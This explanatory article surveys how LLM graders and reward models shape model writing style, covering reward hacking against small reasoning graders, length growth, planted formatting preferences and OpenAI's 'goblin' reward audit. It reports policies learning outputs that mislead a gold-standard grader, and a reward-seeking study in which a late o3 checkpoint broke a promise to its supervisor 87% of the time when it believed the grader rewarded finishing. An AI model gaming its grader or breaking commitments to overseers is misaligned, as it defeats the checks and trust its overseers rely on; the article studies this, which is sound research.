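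A grader's agreement with the gold standard on fixed answers did not predict whether policies trained against it would score well. The 14B grader with rubrics agreed with the gold standard slightly more than any other, yet its policies learned to exploit it. The 4B grader agreed less than either 14B version, but its policies scored far higher on the gold standard. Using a larger grader without reasoning delayed the decline in gold-standard scores and raised their peak, but neither this nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

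The success of the reasoning graders was also misleading. The researchers read the answers and found that some policies had learned to produce outputs that misled the gold-standard grader. One policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B against the 4B reasoning grader, did so consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the gold-standard grader's instructions to target the problem did not help.

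The same policy also scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a public test in which a different model, GPT-4.1, compares pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did less well, so the effect also depends on the starting policy.

Policies trained against a small reasoning grader learned to get undeserved high scores from it. They also got them from the larger gold-standard grader, but only when the small grader had learned to copy the gold standard's reasoning. The small grader probably picked up some of the larger one's errors along with its judgement. If so, a second grader that has shared origins with the training grader is a weak check on it, for style as well as for quality.

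Gold-standard scores for these policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A rare output would spread in roughly this way under steady reinforcement. If it began in one answer in 10,000 and training doubled its odds every 50 steps, it would reach 1% of answers after about 330 steps and half of them after about 660. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a developer who reads a few dozen answers early in a run could miss a habit that later appears in most answers.

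### Answer length over repeated rounds

This study and the tests of grading formats by Zhang and colleagues measured scores, not style. Training studies report length more readily than any other style feature because it needs no special measurement.

In the best-known case, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and grader. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, with β at 0.1, and the trained model wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

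| Model | Average answer length | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds of DPO | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The answers more than doubled in length while the win rate doubled. GPT-4 chose the winners, so a bias towards longer answers may explain part of the improvement, as Yuan and colleagues noted. In a blind test on 50 prompts, they also preferred the later models' answers to the baseline's by growing margins, but people may favour longer answers too.

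The rubric gives some reason to suspect that the grader changed the model's style. It awards up to five points, one for each level of quality reached. An answer earns the fourth point if it addresses the question comprehensively and reads as though an AI assistant wrote it, even if it could be slightly more concise. The fifth goes to an answer that is, among other things, "engaging, and insightful". The study measured the length of answers but not whether they came to sound more like an AI assistant.

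The experiment can't show how much of the added length came from the grader, because the grader changed between rounds along with the policy, and the second round used 6,942 pairs, up from 3,964 in the first. Yuan and colleagues also used a different model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training. If Claude 2 rated longer answers higher, those comparisons could have favored longer answers even where the training grader did not.

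*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares repeated DPO with and without a penalty on length, using a separately trained reward model to label the answers. Without the penalty, the policy's answers after three rounds were about three times as long as GPT-4's, with meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. Its win rate rose quickly, but was only 12% after a correction for length. With the penalty, length did not increase significantly. Repeated training on the policy's own answers therefore doesn't have to lengthen them, and most of the increase here came from the reward.

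*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a version of the self-rewarding method with length control. Average length stayed between 1,528 and 1,576 over four rounds, while the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 7.91 to 8.03.

A reward for length can make a policy's output far too short or far too long. In the Indian-language project, a reward for the shortest reasoning reduced the reasoning to zero length. A reward that pulled reasoning toward a target length shortened it by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty so that the policy had no artificial target.

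Answers can also grow longer when the grader doesn't reward length, and a developer who saw only the longer answers could easily blame the grader. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares two ways of turning the same underlying model's verdicts into a reward, using questions with known answers, and checks all 25,600 rollouts in each run against the answer key. The new method's probabilities were off by an average of 7 percentage points, against 14 for the ordinary method, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Answers still became longer, "without any rise in reward".

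### Planted preferences for bold text and lists

A stronger test is to give a grader or reward model a known preference and see whether the policy learns the matching habit. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*.

The study first tested several models for existing preferences, using 200 matched pairs of answers per feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.8% and the version with a list 75.8%. In existing datasets, people also chose answers with bold text and lists more often, but usually by a smaller margin than GPT-4.

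To make a reward model prefer bold text, the researchers took up to 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and removed every pair that contained bold text. They then added a small number of pairs in which the answer with bold text was always the better one, and trained the reward model on the mixture. They repeated the process separately for lists.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers bold text | Reward model prefers lists |
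|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The 0.70% in the table is at most about 500 pairs. The planted pairs have an unusually strong effect because their two answers differ only in the feature. In ordinary pairs, a grader's preference for a feature is mixed with differences in substance, so it would take many more pairs to produce the same effect.

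The researchers then used four reward models to train copies of the same policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The policy wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. The reward model with extra bold pairs made the policy use more bold text, and the one with a planted preference for both features increased the use of both. Since the policies had the same starting point, prompts and algorithm, the difference between them came from the reward models. This is about the strongest published evidence that a preference in the reward causes a habit of style.

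Training against the reward model with no planted pairs also increased both features, even though that model was nearly neutral about lists in matched pairs. In the policy's own answers, lists may have accompanied content that the reward model scored highly. The reward model's slight preference for bold text could also have increased lists, since bold labels often appear in them. Training can therefore change a feature even when the reward model is nearly neutral about it in matched pairs.

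A win rate on matched pairs also doesn't measure δ. A reward model might score the bold version higher in 88% of pairs by a margin of 0.01 or by a margin of 1, and the formula predicts very different habits in the two cases. Developers who use a reward model can record the average difference in reward as well as the win rate.

*From Lists to Emojis* also compares training on a fixed set of answers with training on new ones, starting from a policy with milder habits and giving each method the same number of prompts. With the fixed set, one round of DPO on all 60,000 prompts somewhat increased the use of bold text and lists. Three rounds of 20,000 prompts, each with new answers and an updated reference model, increased it much more. PPO, an older RL algorithm that also scores new rollouts throughout training, also led to a larger increase than the fixed set. The first round of 20,000 prompts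 had about the same effect as the whole fixed set, so the further increase came from repeatedly scoring new answers from the updated policy. This fits the prediction that a habit compounds when the reference model moves with the policy.

The graders in this experiment were reward models trained on pairs of responses, not language models following written instructions, and the researchers chose which bias to plant. The experiment shows that a bias in the reward can change a policy's style, but not how often ordinary graders cause such a change.

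### A reward for structure

In *Align to Structure*, Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write better-organised long essays, and examined the resulting writing. They prompted Qwen2 72B to grade each essay from 0 to 5 on logical flow, on how well it moved from general to specific points, and on balance. The reward was the average of these grades, with a KL penalty of 0.03 and a deduction for essays shorter than the target length.

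The grader had agreed reasonably well with expert human graders beforehand. On essays by high-school students, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.47 for coherence, 0.44 for organisation and 0.39 for balance. With correlations of this size, the grader could easily have had a preference that the experts did not share.

After training, the policy used more connectives such as "therefore", "however" and "moreover", and more headings such as "Introduction", "Claim 1" and "Conclusion". Kim and colleagues noticed this by reading the essays and did not count them. They also judged that the arguments flowed more smoothly. The grader's instructions did not mention headings or connectives, but these are the most visible signs of organisation and a small model can easily add them.

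In a separate run, the researchers rewarded essays for seeming human, using a classifier instead of a prompted grader. A program broke each essay into a tree of relations between its parts, such as cause or contrast, and the classifier used this tree and the text to estimate whether a person had written the essay. The policy also received small extra rewards for passages whose structure was more typical of people than of language models.

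The share of these human-like structures rose during training and levelled off after about 50 steps. It slowly fell in a comparison run that used a general-purpose reward model trained on human preferences. The grader's scores for organisation had little or no correlation with the classifier's scores for human-like structure, so a language model can give an essay a high score for organisation even if a person would not have organised it that way.

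The runs show that different rewards can train the same small policy to write different kinds of prose. They don't completely isolate the grader's effect, because the human-like run also had extra rewards for individual passages. None of these rewards checked facts. One sample essay calls John Stuart Mill a prominent relativist, when Mill defended a single standard of right and wrong based on happiness. A model of this size could have made that mistake before training, but a grader that scores only flow, organisation and balance does little to correct it.

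### Writing for the grader on purpose

In all of these experiments, the policy could acquire its habit without learning that a grader existed. Essays with headings scored higher, so training made headings more likely. The stock phrases that over-trained Constitutional AI models added to their replies arose in the same way. A more capable model might also predict what its grader rewards and write accordingly.

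In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and its beliefs about that grader guide what it does. The grader can be any process that scores outputs. In the experiments, it was a fictional OpenAI system for scoring code.

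Pleasing users and scoring well with a grader usually require the same behavior, because graders mostly reward what users want. The researchers therefore gave copies of a model beliefs in which users want one thing and the grader rewards another. They used three choices in Python code that have no right answer: compact list comprehensions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping when one occurs.

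For each choice, a language model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards one style and users prefer the other. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents covered only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers taught the copies these beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a test and act on that suspicion.

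The experiment describes users and the grader as having opposite preferences, so the same code can't satisfy both. A model told only that the grader rewards comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Models reasoned this way in preliminary tests.

The researchers then compared the code from the two copies:

> gap = logit(share of comprehensions when the grader favours them) − logit(share when the grader favours loops), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

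If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap in log-odds is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2, in the grader's favour. If both copies write comprehensions 60% of the time, the gap is zero. The copies may have a strong tendency to write comprehensions, but their beliefs about the grader don't affect it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target every time. For the grader-pleasing version, reversing the beliefs about the grader and users changed the share of comprehensions by 81 percentage points. The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear, because its gap leaned slightly toward the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the fact that the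 original model already leaned toward the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The fourth authority, EU law, was a control with little relevance to a coding model.

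Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The change was therefore specific to the grader, since a general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described would have widened those gaps too. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task involving a broken promise. The growth was smaller and less certain on two other sets, and the researchers don't know why.

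Beliefs about the grader affected promise-keeping as well as code style. In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%.

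The evidence is limited to a single RL run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and some copies failed to recall the documents while working. The researchers tested whether later checkpoints absorb documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that neither explains the trend. They also stress that reward-seeking depends on context. A model that reasons about graders when it writes code may rely on what generally pleases users when it chats, so these results don't show that reasoning about graders shapes the tone of chat models.

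Telling a model that graders penalize compliments would affect a reinforced habit differently from reward-seeking. If training has made compliments more likely, the information should have little effect on the habit, and removing it takes new training. A reward-seeking model could drop the compliments as soon as it believed the information. It could also adopt a style that no grader had ever rewarded, because it was mistaken about what the grader rewards. Comparing the rewards for answers with and without that style would then show no bonus to explain it.

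## Measuring a change of style and tracing it to a reward

Before blaming a grader for a model's new habit, a developer has to establish that the habit is new. Readers' impressions are unreliable because people who notice an odd word once tend to keep noticing it. The developer can count the word in enough answers from an old and a new version of the model to see whether it has become more common. Comparing those counts with the training record can then show whether a reward was responsible.

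### Choosing what to count

Model-written and human prose differ even in phrases that few readers would notice. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted four-word phrases in large collections of both. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model-written text and 870 times in the human text.

Researchers often measure style with a list of features drawn up by the linguist Douglas Biber. The list has 66 or 67 entries, depending on the version, and covers both grammar and vocabulary. As *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) explains, the entries include nominalizations (nouns with endings such as -tion, -ness and -ment) and present participial clauses (such as "After visualizing our data through histograms").

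Word counts need to be adjusted for the length and number of answers. In the self-rewarding experiment, answers more than doubled in length, so a word that kept the same rate per 1,000 words would have appeared in far more answers. Reporting both this rate and the share of answers that contain the word separates a change in word use from a change in length.

Testing many features produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 66 features will flag about three of them even if nothing has changed. To limit these false alarms, developers can choose a few features before they look at the answers, or search half of the answers for candidates and test those on the other half.

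Someone also has to read a sample of the matches, because a program that searches for "goblin" will count "goblin shark" too. When OpenAI looked for other creatures in its models' writing, it decided that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit as goblins, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Comparing like with like

The cleanest way to compare checkpoints is to give them all the same held-out prompts, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tested a small Qwen model this way on 62 prompts after every 50 steps of RL. Many of the checkpoints claimed to have feelings or to be conscious. Many also answered yes to any question, so simply counting these claims would have overstated the change. Control questions whose correct answer is no can reveal this bias.

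Real conversations are a weaker basis for comparison because users' requests change as well as the model. After the press reported in April 2026 that ChatGPT often mentioned goblins, some users probably asked it about them, which would have raised the number of mentions even if the model had not changed.

Comparing two versions of a model shows that its style has changed, and comparing them with human text shows whether it now writes more or less like people. The human text has to be of the same genre, or the comparison will mostly measure differences between genres, such as advice and fiction. To keep the genre the same, Reinhart and colleagues (*Do LLMs write like humans?*, PNAS, 2025) gave each model 500 words of a human text, had it write the next 500, and compared the result with the author's own continuation.

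*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a study that measured 66 of Biber's features in the writing of six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3. The instruction-tuned models (those trained to answer requests) used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier that had to decide whether a passage was written by a person or by one of the six models, and which one, was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

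Reinhart and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models differed from people more than base models did, which suggests that much of the difference arises after pretraining. The comparison doesn't show that a grader is responsible, because several stages of training lie between a base model and a finished one. In the two families that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied, most of the drift in the writing occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

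Human writing also varies from one passage to the next, and a small difference between a model and a person may be no larger than that. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this by scaling the difference:

> stylistic shift = average difference between model and human passages / standard error of the difference between consecutive human passages

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) uses human revisions of essays as a baseline for edits by models. When people revised essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. Minimal edits by models increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and reduced pronouns by 31% to 56%.

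Not all differences are that large. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used style features to separate human scientific writing from text that models had produced or altered. Given one text of each kind, its statistical model would correctly identify which was which about 65% of the time. The human originals contained more words expressing trust, but this pattern did not hold in a second, paraphrased set of texts. A developer who finds a change on one set of prompts should therefore check for it on another.

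Known markers of machine writing also go out of date. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024, used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. A newer model that avoids these words may overuse others.

A model can change within weeks while keeping its name. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it later that month to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the model's answers to health questions became about 12% shorter on average, falling from 3,361 to 2,970 characters between the versions of 7 and 29 October. OpenAI's announcement included no results comparing flattery in the two versions. To measure that change, an outsider would need saved answers from the earlier version, with the date and exact version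 recorded.

### How many answers it takes

Rare words need very large samples. If a share p₁ of the old model's answers contain a word and a share p₂ of the new model's do, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. Suppose the number of answers containing a word rises from 1 to 2.75 per 1,000. OpenAI reported the same proportional rise for "goblin" after GPT-5.1 but published no starting rate, so 1 per 1,000 is an assumption. The top line of the formula comes to about 0.0294 and the bottom to 0.00000306, so the comparison needs roughly 9,600 answers from each model. About 10 of the old model's answers and 26 of the new model's would contain the word.

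| Change to detect | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|
| Bold text in 30% of answers, rising to 40% | 350 |
| A word in 1 answer per 1,000, rising to 2.75 | 9,600 |
| A word in 1 answer per 1,000, rising to 1.52 | 73,000 |

A developer who tests all 66 Biber features and sets a stricter threshold to prevent false alarms would need nearly 22,000 answers to detect the change in the second row.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and several answers to one prompt are not. If a developer collects m answers per prompt, and ρ measures how alike those answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, the effective sample is:

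> effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 960 prompts, ten answers to each and ρ at 0.1, the 9,600 answers are worth only about 5,050.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) illustrates the problem of small samples. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words and the tuned model used none in 9,241. If both models used em dashes at the same underlying rate, all four would still fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time, and more often if dashes cluster in particular essays. The same essays give better evidence of a change in the use of Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. The base model used 28 Markdown features and the tuned model used five.

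### Linking the change to a reward

The most direct evidence is that outputs with the feature earn more than outputs without it. A reward audit checks this with the rollouts and rewards saved from training:

> uplift = average, over tasks, of (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it)

The developer has to compare replies within each task. Suppose the policy writes ten replies to a request for a joke and ten to a question about tax. Five of the jokes and one of the tax answers mention a goblin. Every joke earns 0.8 and every tax answer 0.5, with or without a goblin, so the uplift within each task is zero. If the developer pools all 20 replies, those with goblins average 0.75 and those without average 0.61, but this difference comes entirely from the tasks. Under GRPO, only the uplift within a task can affect training.

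An audit of this kind can still be wrong, because a reply with a goblin may be livelier throughout, and the liveliness may raise the reward. Developers can test this by replacing the goblin with a plain noun and scoring the reply again. The original and edited replies form a matched pair drawn from the policy's own writing.

An audit needs a specific feature to measure, but a reward model's scores don't show which features raised them. OpenAI has described a method called ARGO that searches for a readable description of what a reward model prefers. One model writes candidate rubrics. A grader uses each rubric to choose between pairs of answers, and the rubric's score depends on how often those choices match the reward model's. RL then trains the rubric writer to produce higher-scoring rubrics, and the writer's next prompt includes its earlier attempts. If the best rubrics keep mentioning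 whimsy, the developer can measure whimsy in the audit. The audit is still necessary because a rubric can match the reward model's choices without correctly describing the reason for them.

If a reward added at step 400 caused a stylistic feature to become more common, the feature should be roughly stable until then and start to rise afterwards. A feature that has been rising since step 100 must have had some other cause at first. Checkpoints saved every 50 steps would show the difference, provided nothing else in training changed at step 400.

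If a reward causes a habit, more of the reward should produce more of the habit. By the formula in the previous section, a word that starts in 1 answer per 1,000 would rise to about 1.6 per 1,000 with a bonus of half of β, 2.7 with a bonus equal to β, and 7.3 with a bonus of twice β. A rise like the one in "goblin" after GPT-5.1 would therefore need a bonus about equal to β. Real training won't match these figures exactly, but a larger bonus should still produce a higher rate. Training copies of the policy with different weights on the suspect reward can test this.

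The strongest test is to change only the reward, as *From Lists to Emojis* did with its planted preferences. A large developer can do this with less compute by resuming training from the checkpoint saved just before the suspect reward was introduced, once with the reward and once without it.

A replacement reward with the opposite preference makes a better comparison than no reward. OpenAI used a similar contrast in its study of reward-seeking, partly because training on material about a coding style may make that style more salient, whatever the model believes about its grader. Similarly, any reward for playful writing gives the model more practice at playful writing. Comparing two rewards for playful writing, one that gives higher scores for mentioning creatures and one that gives lower scores, would isolate the effect of the preference for creatures.

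One run of each kind isn't enough, because RL can give different results from the same starting point. Zhong trained the Qwen model 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. The 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. Some wrote declarations of love for the universe, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and results probably vary more between runs when the reward has no criteria than when it follows a rubric.

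If a developer trains one policy against each of two graders, and one grader favors mentions of goblins, the policy trained with that grader has a 1 in 2 chance of mentioning goblins more often even when the choice of grader makes no difference. With three runs per grader, the chance that all three runs with that grader mention goblins more often than all three runs with the other is 1 in 20, and with five runs per grader, the chance of the same complete separation is 1 in 252.

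### OpenAI's creature words

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published one of the few accounts of a developer tracing a habit of style to a reward, in this case its models' use of the word "goblin". After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one example that users reported: "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

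These counts come from live conversations rather than fixed prompts, and OpenAI's text doesn't define the rate behind the percentages. The timing suggests that the change came from the new model, but a new model can differ from the old one in almost every part of its training.

The next clue came with GPT-5.4 in early 2026. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which worked through a system prompt, and the prompt for "Nerdy" asked for playful language that undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

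> Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
>
> all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34
>
> ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. Some of that difference must come from the Nerdy prompt, which would elicit whimsical language even from a model that had never been rewarded for it. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. Running the same requests with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove the effect of any such difference in topic.

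The change between models is more informative than the rate in one model, because the prompt's effect may have been similar in both. PC Gamer reported figures from OpenAI that compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
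| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

The rise is largest in Nerdy, the personality with the suspect reward, as we would expect if the reward caused it. But OpenAI says it applied this reward only in the Nerdy condition, so the reward can't explain the rises in Quirky and Friendly unless the habit spread between similar personalities. Quirky and Friendly may also have had their own rewards for playful language, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

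OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to audit the rewards by comparing RL training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with a positive result in 16. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, 16 or more of 21 datasets would give a positive result about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if OpenAI had suspected this reward in advance, but it picked the reward out from among others. If it examined 20 rewards, the chance that at least one would give a result this strong by luck is about 23%. If there were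 42 datasets, with a positive result in 32, the chance for a single reward drops below one in a thousand. The reward that stood out also belonged to the personality where the goblins were concentrated, which makes the evidence stronger than these probabilities alone would.

OpenAI also doesn't report the size of the uplift, so the margin in the 76.2% of datasets where the reward favoured creatures could be small or large. GRPO could amplify even a small margin, but OpenAI doesn't name the RL algorithm it used or say how much weight this reward had relative to others. It also reports no rewritten outputs, so the reward may have favoured playful metaphors in general, of which goblins were a common kind. That would be a reasonable preference for a reward meant to encourage a playful personality, and the policy could easily have satisfied it by repeating the same few creatures.

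OpenAI also does not say what computed the reward. Mother Jones reported that human evaluators ranked the responses, but this is not in OpenAI's post. Bogdanovici's personal blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists possibilities including a separate reward model, a language model acting as a grader, human preferences and a style classifier. OpenAI may have used a prompted grader, which would be a natural choice for judging whether a reply sounds nerdy, but this is a guess. Rewards from people can also change a model's tone. According to Infobae, OpenAI attributed the flattery in replies from an April 2025 version of GPT-4o partly to the weight it had given to users' immediate ratings, such as a thumbs-up.

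The reward applied only to Nerdy training, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins elsewhere. It tracked the rate of mentions over training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour. This is plausible because the model uses the same parameters with and without the prompt.

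The two rates would also rise together if some other part of training encouraged mentions of creatures with or without the prompt. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by repeating the run without the Nerdy tasks and checking whether mentions without the prompt still rose, but it doesn't report doing this.

The parallel rise in the training samples is also hard to reconcile with the figures for each personality, where Nerdy's rate grew 40-fold and the default's grew by 64%. The two measurements may not conflict, since one follows samples during training and the other compares two released models in live use. The samples without the Nerdy prompt may also have included other kinds of playful prompts. Still, the rise was much less even in the released models than in the training samples, and OpenAI's post doesn't discuss the difference.

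OpenAI also describes how the habit could persist from one model to the next. The reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the policy's rollouts. When OpenAI uses some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns the word by imitation. Its own rollouts then mention goblins more often from the start, which a reward can then reinforce. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

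Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) presents a single reward mechanism as the source of the habit. OpenAI is a little more careful, describing the reward as one of many small incentives that shape a model and saying that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. That caution seems right. The audit, the concentration in one personality and the large rise there make it likely that the reward increased the use of creature words in Nerdy replies, but the evidence that it also spread them to other replies is weaker.

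OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. Withdrawing the personality's prompt would reduce mentions even if the model itself stayed the same, so the drop alone doesn't show that the training reward caused them. If Nerdy's users moved to personalities with the average rate of mentions for non-Nerdy responses, the shares above imply a fall of about two-thirds.

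The released GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded the Nerdy replies from the comparison. The fine-tuning loop would explain this, since the new model could learn to mention goblins from examples without receiving the Nerdy prompt from a user. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the same reward may also have affected it directly during RL. Its pretraining text could also have contained more mentions of goblins, some of them written by earlier models.

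OpenAI could separate the effect of the reward from that of the goblin-filled examples by training four copies of GPT-5.5: one with both, one with neither, one with only the reward, and one with only the examples. It could then repeat the runs. This would be very expensive for a flagship model, though a smaller model might show the same pattern. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together, and it doesn't seem to have published any later run that changed only the reward. If its newer models mention fewer goblins, either change could be the reason.

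## Ruling out other causes of the same change

Human labels, users' votes, length penalties and copied text can change a model's style without a language-model grader. They tend to act at different stages of training and on different prompts and features, so a developer can often rule out several of them before doing a controlled training run.

### What human raters like

People labelled preference pairs before language models did, and their preferences could also cause a change in style. If they did, people should prefer the response with the stylistic feature when two responses are otherwise alike, and models trained only on human labels should show the feature too. A grader is the more likely cause when it favours the feature more strongly than people do.

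Length is the oldest example of a style change that can have other causes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter policies on three sets of preference pairs that no grader had labelled. People labelled the first set, and votes on the StackExchange forums determined the preferences in the second. For the third, a program prompted a model for a good answer and a deliberately unhelpful one.

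All three policies wrote longer answers after training. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. They also trained policies on a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length.

| Source of the labels | Average length, in tokens | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
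|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100, rising to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Forum votes | 203, rising to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Program | 59, rising to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are measured against the model before RL. On the human-labelled set, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer responses, and a reward that ignored content did almost as well as the learned one. Language models judged the responses in place of human raters, so some of both results may reflect a bias toward length in those models.

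The reward model had still learned its preference for length from people's choices. When the researchers balanced the human-labelled pairs for length, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Those policies are old, but people still seem to favour length. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 participants read or listened to answers and rated them. Longer answers got higher ratings in both text and audio, and the effect was about 40% larger in text. Listeners can't see headings or lists, so layout can't be the whole reason longer answers rated higher.

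Overused words are harder to explain. Juzek and Ward (*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that GPT-3.5 used more than human authors did and that became much more common in scientific abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no evident reason. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. The raters rejected abstracts that opened with "delve" about 58% of the time and had no clear preference on the others.

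In their second, larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continue 9,853 abstracts from their halfway point. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. They then had the Instruct model write many versions of other abstracts, and picked 30 pairs of equally long versions in which one had far more of the words that Instruct overuses. Participants from Africa (90%) and Southeast Asia (10%), chosen to resemble the people who label training data, preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

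This preference is real but small. Under the Bradley-Terry model it corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.10, which at a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the version with more of these words by 2.6. Repeated rounds or a weaker KL penalty could produce a much larger effect, as earlier examples showed. But when that version included "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, so they seemed to dislike the word whose use rose most. By then they may have learned to recognise it as a sign of machine writing. The people who labelled Llama's training data would have had less reason to see it that way.

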